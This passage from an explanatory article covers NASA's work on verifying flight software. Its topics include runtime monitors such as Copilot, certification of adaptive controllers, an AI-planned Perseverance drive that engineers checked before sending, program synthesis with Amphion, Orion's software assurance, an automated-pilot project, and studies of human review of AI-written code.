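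The group used the results to design a combined method for K9's next executive. The model checker generates all plans up to a certain size, along with the formulas each plan should satisfy, and a runtime tool checks that the executive obeys those formulas. This avoids both the testers' unsystematic plans and the work of writing formulas by hand. Ames has since gone further with FRET, a tool that turns structured English into formal specifications and can produce monitors from them, as Goodloe, Munoz and Perez explain in their slides *Formal Methods for Space at NASA Langley*.

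### When the software learns

K9's executive followed fixed rules, so the teams could usually say what counted as an error. Deciding that is often the hardest part of verifying software that learns. Stephen Jacklin, Lowry's colleague at Ames, examined the problem for aircraft in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (2008).

A flight controller has settings called gains, which determine how strongly it responds to a difference between the aircraft's desired and actual motion. Many aircraft switch between stored sets of gains for different speeds and altitudes, and engineers can test every set in advance. A learning controller works out new settings during flight. It might keep a damaged aircraft flying in a condition that no engineer had foreseen, but a fault in the controller could make a healthy aircraft impossible to fly. As of 2008, the US Federal Aviation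 Administration (FAA) had not certified any learning controller for civilian airspace.

Jacklin reviewed 25 topics in the FAA's guidelines for flight software and judged six of them, including requirements, test cases and performance, to be harder for adaptive systems. Engineers want the controller to cope with damage, but they can't list every kind of damage or say exactly how the controller should respond to each. Jacklin describes such requirements as "only notionally known".

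Learning also causes technical problems. A controller learns from its errors, so once it flies well it has little to learn from and may start adjusting to noise in the sensors. Engineers can add small disturbances to keep it learning, but then it flies less steadily. If it learns too fast, it may begin to oscillate. According to Jacklin, engineers usually need detailed simulations to find a good compromise. Such simulations are a form of testing, which Lowry thought inadequate even for software that does not learn.

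The tools from the rover experiment solve only a small part of this. A controller can be free of deadlocks and data races and still learn the wrong settings. A tool like DBRover could check a formula stating that the aircraft must never exceed a certain angle, and the check would not depend on how the controller learns. But finding a violation in a test does not help an aircraft already in the air.

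### Monitors that fly

NASA has since developed runtime verification that works during a mission. Its Langley and Ames centers maintain Copilot, a language for writing monitors, which began as a research project in 2008. A Copilot monitor reads values such as temperature at regular intervals and checks them against a rule. If they break the rule, the monitor calls a handler, which is separate code meant to bring the system into a safe state.

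Goodloe and colleagues give the example of a heater that should switch off if the temperature rises by more than 25 between readings four times in a row. If the readings are 10, 40, 70, 100 and 130, the first rise is only 10 because the monitor starts from an assumed earlier reading of 0. The next four rises are 30 each, so the monitor calls the handler at the fifth reading.

Copilot turns such a rule into C code or a chip design. A companion tool, Ogma, generates the software that connects the monitor to common flight and robotics systems. NASA has flown these monitors, and Langley uses them on drone test flights, according to the Copilot project's website.

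Monitors on real aircraft have to be reliable, and an error in Copilot's code generator could affect every monitor it produces. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026), by Ryan Scott, Ivan Perez and colleagues, describes a tool that produces a machine-checked proof, for each monitor, that the C code behaves exactly as the Copilot rule requires. Engineers can then trust the code without having to trust the generator. The proof uses a method called bisimulation. It shows that the rule and the code start in matching states, and that if they match before a step, they also match after it, so they match for as long as the monitor runs.

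The proof does not show that the rule is the right one. In his talk *The Road to Safe Space Exploration*, Perez presents monitoring as a way to assure systems that would cost too much to verify formally or test fully. Unlike a proof about the system itself, a monitor gives assurance only if it detects the danger in time and there is a safe state to go to. A rover can usually stop and wait for help from Earth, but an aircraft has to keep flying.

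### Testing learned components before flight

NASA engineers also look on the ground for failures of learned components. *AI Verification Tools*, a set of slides from Ames by Adrian Agogino, describes several tools for this. One, SafeDNN, extracts rules from a neural network so that engineers can try to prove properties of those rules. Another method puts the requirement on the whole system instead of the learned part. For example, it may be impossible to specify what a camera network should output for every possible image of a runway, but engineers can require that the aircraft stay on the runway.

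A third tool, AdaStress, uses reinforcement learning, a form of learning by trial and error, to search for the situations where a system is most likely to fail. It treats the system as a black box and has found previously unknown failures. It is much more efficient than random testing but has the same basic limit as all testing.

Agogino also lists SysAI, which looks for a system's "safety envelopes", the conditions under which it operates safely. Lowry had rejected the idea of such an envelope for reused code, and his objection applies equally to a neural network if the envelope is based on a sample of tests.

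In their poster *Verification and Validation for AI-Enabled Autonomy*, Lin and Logsdon, two interns at NASA's Goddard center, review the available methods. They conclude that learned behavior makes complete specifications and exhaustive testing impractical, and that evidence about a model does not automatically carry over to the system around it. They recommend combining formal methods, testing and monitoring, but their framework for doing so is still a plan.

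### An AI-planned drive on Mars

In December 2025, generative AI planned two drives for the Mars rover Perseverance, the first that AI had planned on another world. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), engineers used Anthropic's Claude models to study orbital images and terrain slope data. The AI identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples and produced a route with waypoints, work human planners normally do. Perseverance drove 210 meters on December 8 and 246 meters on December 10.

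The AI worked on Earth, so the engineers could check each plan before the rover acted on it. They ran the drive commands through a digital twin, a virtual copy of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables to confirm that the commands were compatible with the flight software. During the drive, the rover's own software still chose between possible paths.

This is far easier than certifying the AI, because the engineers only had to establish that two plans were safe to send, not how the model would behave on all other Martian terrain. A digital twin can still miss a hazard that the orbital images don't show, which is one reason to leave the final choice of path to the rover. The approach also requires time to check each plan. A learning flight controller changes its behavior in flight, so engineers can't run each change through a simulator first.

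## Building certifiable software for navigation, Orion and an automated pilot

Model checkers and monitors look for errors in existing software. Lowry also proposed generating software from a specification, in a way that would make certification cheaper. Certification is the process by which an authority accepts software as safe enough to fly. Lowry held that certifying critical software costs more than developing it.

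Aerospace companies were already using code generators in 2002. Lowry cites studies in which programmers wrote about the same number of lines per day whatever language they used, so they get more done if each line does more. He suggested that with a generator, Cassini's programmers could in theory have produced Mars Pathfinder's software, five times as long by his count, in the time they spent on Cassini's. But if certification takes 70 percent of a budget, even a generator that eliminated all other costs would save only 30 percent.

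The code generators of the day did little to reduce the cost of certification. They worked like compilers, and engineers could not see why a generator had produced a particular line. With few exceptions, checking a generator's input therefore did not count towards certifying its output. Spacecraft also need efficient code because their radiation-hardened computers are limited, but Lowry warned that a generator that optimizes its code can create unintended interactions between distant parts of a program.

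### Reading a program off a proof

Lowry's group tried to solve this with program synthesis, which derives code by logical inference. In the 1980s researchers had used the method for small exercises such as sorting a list. The group later applied it to NASA's own problems with Amphion, a system that let non-programmers specify a problem graphically, as Lowry, Van Baalen and Havelund explain in *Automated Software Engineering Research at NASA Ames*. One version, Amphion/NAV, generated navigation software that estimates a vehicle's position, velocity and orientation from several imperfect sensors.

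The generated programs use Kalman filters. A Kalman filter predicts the vehicle's next state from a model of how that state changes, then corrects the prediction with each new measurement, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. If the predicted altitude is 1,000 meters, the altimeter reads 1,020, and both are equally uncertain, the new estimate is 1,010.

The user specifies how the navigation system drifts over time, how accurate each sensor is and where any radio beacons are. The user also chooses between one filter for all the sensors and several separate ones. If a simulation shows that the generated program estimates altitude too inaccurately, the user can add a radio altimeter to the specification and regenerate the program.

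A theorem prover called SNARK does the central step. It starts from the specification and a set of axioms, which are general facts about navigation, and tries to derive a contradiction from the assumption that no result satisfies the specification. To do so, it has to construct a result that does, and this construction is the program.

In a much simplified example, a program has to compute the distance from an aircraft at *a* to a beacon at *b*, but the two positions use different coordinate systems. One axiom states that convert(*b*) is the beacon's position in the aircraft's coordinates. Another states that length(*a* − *p*) is the distance from *a* to any point *p* in the same coordinates. SNARK assumes that nothing equals the required distance. It then substitutes convert(*b*) for *p* and gets length(*a* − convert(*b*)), which by the axioms is the required distance. This contradicts the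 assumption, and the resulting expression is the program. Further transformations turn such expressions into C++ code that calls Octave, a library of mathematical routines.

The system also uses the proof to explain the program. Each step records which earlier formulas it used, so the system can trace convert(*b*) back to the conversion axiom and to the beacon in the specification. The axioms have short English templates, such as "the position of ..., converted to the coordinates of ...". The system fills these in with names from the specification and joins them in the order of the proof. Reviewers can reach the explanations through links in the generated program.

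The group had also begun to annotate the code so that an independent checker could test whether the program handles physical units and coordinate systems consistently. For example, a speed in meters per second multiplied by a time in seconds gives a length in meters, so adding it to a length in feet is an error. Because the checker examines the finished code, its result does not depend on trusting the generator. Lowry described these results as early. The unit error that caused the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter arose between two separate programs, so the checker could have caught it only if the data passing between them had also been annotated.

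### What the proof leaves open

SNARK proves only that a program follows from the axioms and the specification. If an axiom converts coordinates wrongly, SNARK will produce a wrong program with a valid proof. If the user overstates a sensor's accuracy, the filter will rely on that sensor too much. The filter's estimates are optimal only if the system is linear and the noise follows a particular random pattern. Real vehicles and sensors meet these conditions only approximately.

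The transformation into C++ happens after the proof, and the proof does not cover the Octave routines. A correct formula can also produce a result too large for the number format meant to store it, as happened on Ariane 5.

Reviewers can check a set of axioms once and use it for many programs, which takes less work than checking each program from scratch. Lowry doesn't report how much reviewing time this saved or name an authority that accepted the explanations as evidence.

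He also overstates how many accidents such a tool might have prevented. He counts Mars Polar Lander among the disasters that faulty estimation software contributed to, but the lander's designers had overlooked the bounce of its legs, and code generated from their specification would have had the same omission.

### Tools developed for Orion

NASA's Crew Exploration Vehicle, later called Orion, is a capsule for taking astronauts beyond low Earth orbit. Its builder, Lockheed Martin, chose to generate much of the software from design models, which made Lowry's certification problem a practical one. Lowry published a conference paper on the subject, *Intelligent Software Engineering Tools for NASA's Crew Exploration Vehicle* (2008). NASA's pages describe what his colleagues at Ames built.

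The best documented tool is UML Pathfinder, which NASA's *Error-Detecting Analyzer for Orion Software Models in Development* described in September 2008. Lockheed Martin's engineers designed the less mathematical parts of Orion's software in UML, a standard notation for software diagrams, and a commercial tool generated code from the diagrams. UML Pathfinder translates the diagrams into Java and checks them with the model checker Java PathFinder. It can find concurrency errors and violated requirements in a design before any code exists, when they are much cheaper to fix.

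An early version of the analysis tool was used on a model connected with Pad Abort 1, Orion's first flight test article. The errors NASA specifically reports were in the library supplied with Lockheed Martin's UML tool, whose vendor issued a new release in response. This supports Lowry's warning about generators, because an error in a shared library can affect every program that uses it. It does not show how many errors the analysis tool would have found in Orion's own design.

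Masoud Mansouri-Samani and Tom Pressburger developed UML Pathfinder, using a framework by Peter Mehlitz. NASA's description of the tool does not mention Lowry, but NASA lists him elsewhere as the contact for reliable software at Ames.

There is also little sign that Orion's developers adopted the tool. Ames demonstrated it to Lockheed Martin in August 2007 and to engineers from NASA's Johnson Space Center in July 2008, and the Johnson engineers were interested in "eventually adopting" it. The following April, Othon (2009) wrote in *Applying Formal Methods to NASA Projects* that NASA was still evaluating formal methods for Orion's design. Othon, who worked at Johnson, explained that managers of crewed missions avoid unfamiliar technology because they have little margin for error, and that the methods first had to be proven in the field.

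### How NASA checked Orion's software

Orion's engineers used a commercial code generator for guidance, navigation and control. They drew the algorithms as diagrams in Simulink, a modeling program, and generated C++ from them. Tech Briefs reported in 2017 that they had produced more than 60,000 lines this way by the critical design review. Previously, a designer would write a prototype and turn it into requirements, and a software engineer would then write the flight code from those requirements, with a risk of misunderstanding at each step.

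The team reported savings despite Lowry's doubts about such generators. It needed fewer programmers, and it replaced a detailed requirements review with a review of models that engineers had already run. This is close to Lowry's goal of doing some of the checking on the specification. But the engineers still tested and verified the generated code. The savings are also self-reported, and the team gives no figure for the cost of certification, so it is unclear how much of that cost it avoided.

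Lockheed Martin also selected commercial tools for software verification and automated testing, according to Tech Briefs' *LDRA tool suite*.

An independent NASA team checked the software for safety. In *Agile approach to assuring the safety-critical embedded software for NASA's Orion spacecraft*, Smith, Bradbury and colleagues describe how 22 analysts had more than 800,000 lines of code to check, some written by hand, some bought and some produced by several code generators. Lockheed Martin issued a new release every three months. By the time the analysts reported a problem, the developers had often fixed it or moved on to something else.

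At Lowry's reported rate of 1,000 lines per person per day, 22 people could have model-checked all 800,000 lines in about 36 working days, but the team could not cover even all the safety-critical parts. The comparison is rough, because Lowry's figure came from research on Java programs and the analysts had to check much more than a model checker does, but it suggests that the research was still far from everyday assurance work.

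From 2016 the team used a method it called "follow-the-risk" instead of trying to cover whole areas of the software. Analysts asked what could go wrong with a particular spacecraft capability, then decided what evidence would answer the question. The evidence could come from work ranging from tracing requirements to running independent tests. This produced nearly 300 objectives, and the team worked on the most important first.

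Four analysts tried the method on documents the team had already reviewed and found several very serious problems that the earlier reviews had missed. After the whole team switched, the rate of the most serious findings doubled within a year, while the total number of findings fell. The team's managers wrote this account, and a second review of any document may find new problems. People chose what to examine by judging the risk and accepted that some code would go unexamined. Orion also carries independently developed backup flight software, which avoids the weakness of duplicate backups that Lowry had described.

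### Pilot-in-a-Box

Orion's backup computer uses NASA's core flight software, according to NASA. The software is a set of reusable programs for routine work such as handling commands and managing power. Lowry's automated-pilot project, the Autonomy Operating System, also uses it. NASA says it had certified the software for more than two dozen space missions, but Lowry's 2002 argument implies that this record does not make it safe on an aircraft.

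The project's long-term aim is to let drones, and eventually air taxis, fly among other aircraft without a crew on the ground. In *Autonomy Operating System for UAVs*, Lowry, Bajwa and colleagues (2017) call the part that replaces the pilot "Pilot-in-a-Box". They say it needs a pilot's competencies: knowing the procedures, understanding the situation, thinking ahead and talking to air traffic control.

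The software combines several general reasoning engines. One carries out plans, one diagnoses faults, and others draw logical conclusions or search for solutions that satisfy constraints. Each engine works from a model that people can read and write, such as a list of the aircraft's parts and how they fail. The engines share their conclusions through a common database.

In *Design Considerations for a Variable Autonomy Executive for UAS in the NAS*, Lowry, Bajwa and colleagues give an example from air traffic control. A controller tells an aircraft approaching runway 31 to "intercept the downwind on the right 45". The runway's heading is 310 degrees, and aircraft fly the downwind leg in the opposite direction, at 130 degrees. The software subtracts 45 from 130 and steers the aircraft on a heading of 85 degrees until it reaches that leg. The software usually interprets instructions correctly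 even if the speech recognizer gets 2 to 4 percent of the words wrong.

The group based its standard on the US Federal Aviation Administration's practical test for private pilots. Pilots have to know what to do if they lose radio contact. A typical drone of the time would circle upwards and then fly to a place chosen before takeoff, which could force controllers to clear a wide area of busy airspace. A human pilot follows the last instructions from air traffic control, including what the controller said to expect later.

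In one test, the software had clearance to leave Palo Alto, climb to 3,000 feet and expect 5,000 feet ten minutes after departure. It lost contact while controllers were directing it towards San Jose. The rules then required it to fly directly to San Jose and climb to 5,000 feet at the ten-minute mark, as controllers would expect. The group tested this in the laboratory and with a drone in simulated airspace.

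A program called Decision Maker handles problems for which no written procedure exists. In a simulation, a small aircraft heading for mountains detected an unusually high electric current on its left side. A stuck aileron, a stuck elevator or a faulty sensor could have caused it. Decision Maker first rolled the aircraft gently to each side and got a normal response. It then pitched the nose up and down and got only 60 percent of the expected response, which pointed to the left elevator. The aircraft could no longer climb safely over the mountains, and the extra current would drain its battery on the way around them, so Decision Maker diverted to another airport.

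The group flew a comparable test on an eight-rotor drone whose altimeter had failed. In the flight tests, however, the experimenters acted as air traffic control, and a computer on the ground converted their speech to text. Lowry and colleagues say the system has "only a fraction of the knowledge needed by a pilot".

In *Overview of the PLEXIL Plan Execution Technology and its Applications*, Dalal (2019) still called the project a study of whether the software could feasibly be certifiable and fly safely among other aircraft as a certified pilot would. Successful demonstrations of selected procedures do not establish either point.

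A pilot's test is also weaker evidence about software than about a person. An examiner sees only a few maneuvers, but can assume that a candidate who handles them well will use the same common sense in other situations. Software that passes may have no common sense to fall back on when a situation lies outside its models. The test is a good list of what an automated pilot must be able to do, but certification would also need evidence about how the software handles situations that no examiner tried.

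### AI-written code and its reviewers

Language models can now generate code from a plain English description, but without the proof that Amphion/NAV provided. Lowry expected checking to become the bottleneck for critical software. Recent studies give some idea of whether this happens in commercial and open-source software when language models generate the code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company that set out in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests (proposed code changes) and reached its target in the tenth month, by which time AI had written about 90 percent of the changes. The number of changes per reviewer also doubled. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes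 without comment.

Review therefore did not stop the company from reaching its target, but people did less of it. The share of changes that developers later reversed and the number of later fixes both stayed flat, which is some evidence that quality held up. But these measures count only problems that somebody noticed, so a rare timing error like the Remote Agent's could remain in the code without affecting either.

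Human work seems to have been more of a limit in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing platform GitHub. Using every kind of AI tool raised coding activity by 180 percent, the number of projects by 50 percent and releases by only 30 percent. As Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*, the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for fully autonomous agents because these cannot release software themselves. The 30 percent rise in releases is therefore better compared with the 140 percent rise in coding activity from the other tools, and the gap is still large.

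Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work that remains after the code is written, including review, testing and preparing a release. They estimate that AI's output is a poor substitute for this work, so even unlimited code would increase releases only by a limited amount. They expect the limit to rise if AI writes code that needs less review or takes over more of the later work.

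AI review may not be enough by itself for developers to keep up with AI-written changes. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed and interviewed developers and found no support for the idea that AI review removes this difficulty. The result is a correlation, and developers with the most changes to review may be the most likely to try AI.

None of the three studies examined flight software. A software company can reverse a bad change within minutes and decide for itself how much human review to give up. The builder of a spacecraft or an airliner cannot do either as easily, which suggests that the work of checking would limit the gains from AI-written code more in flight software.
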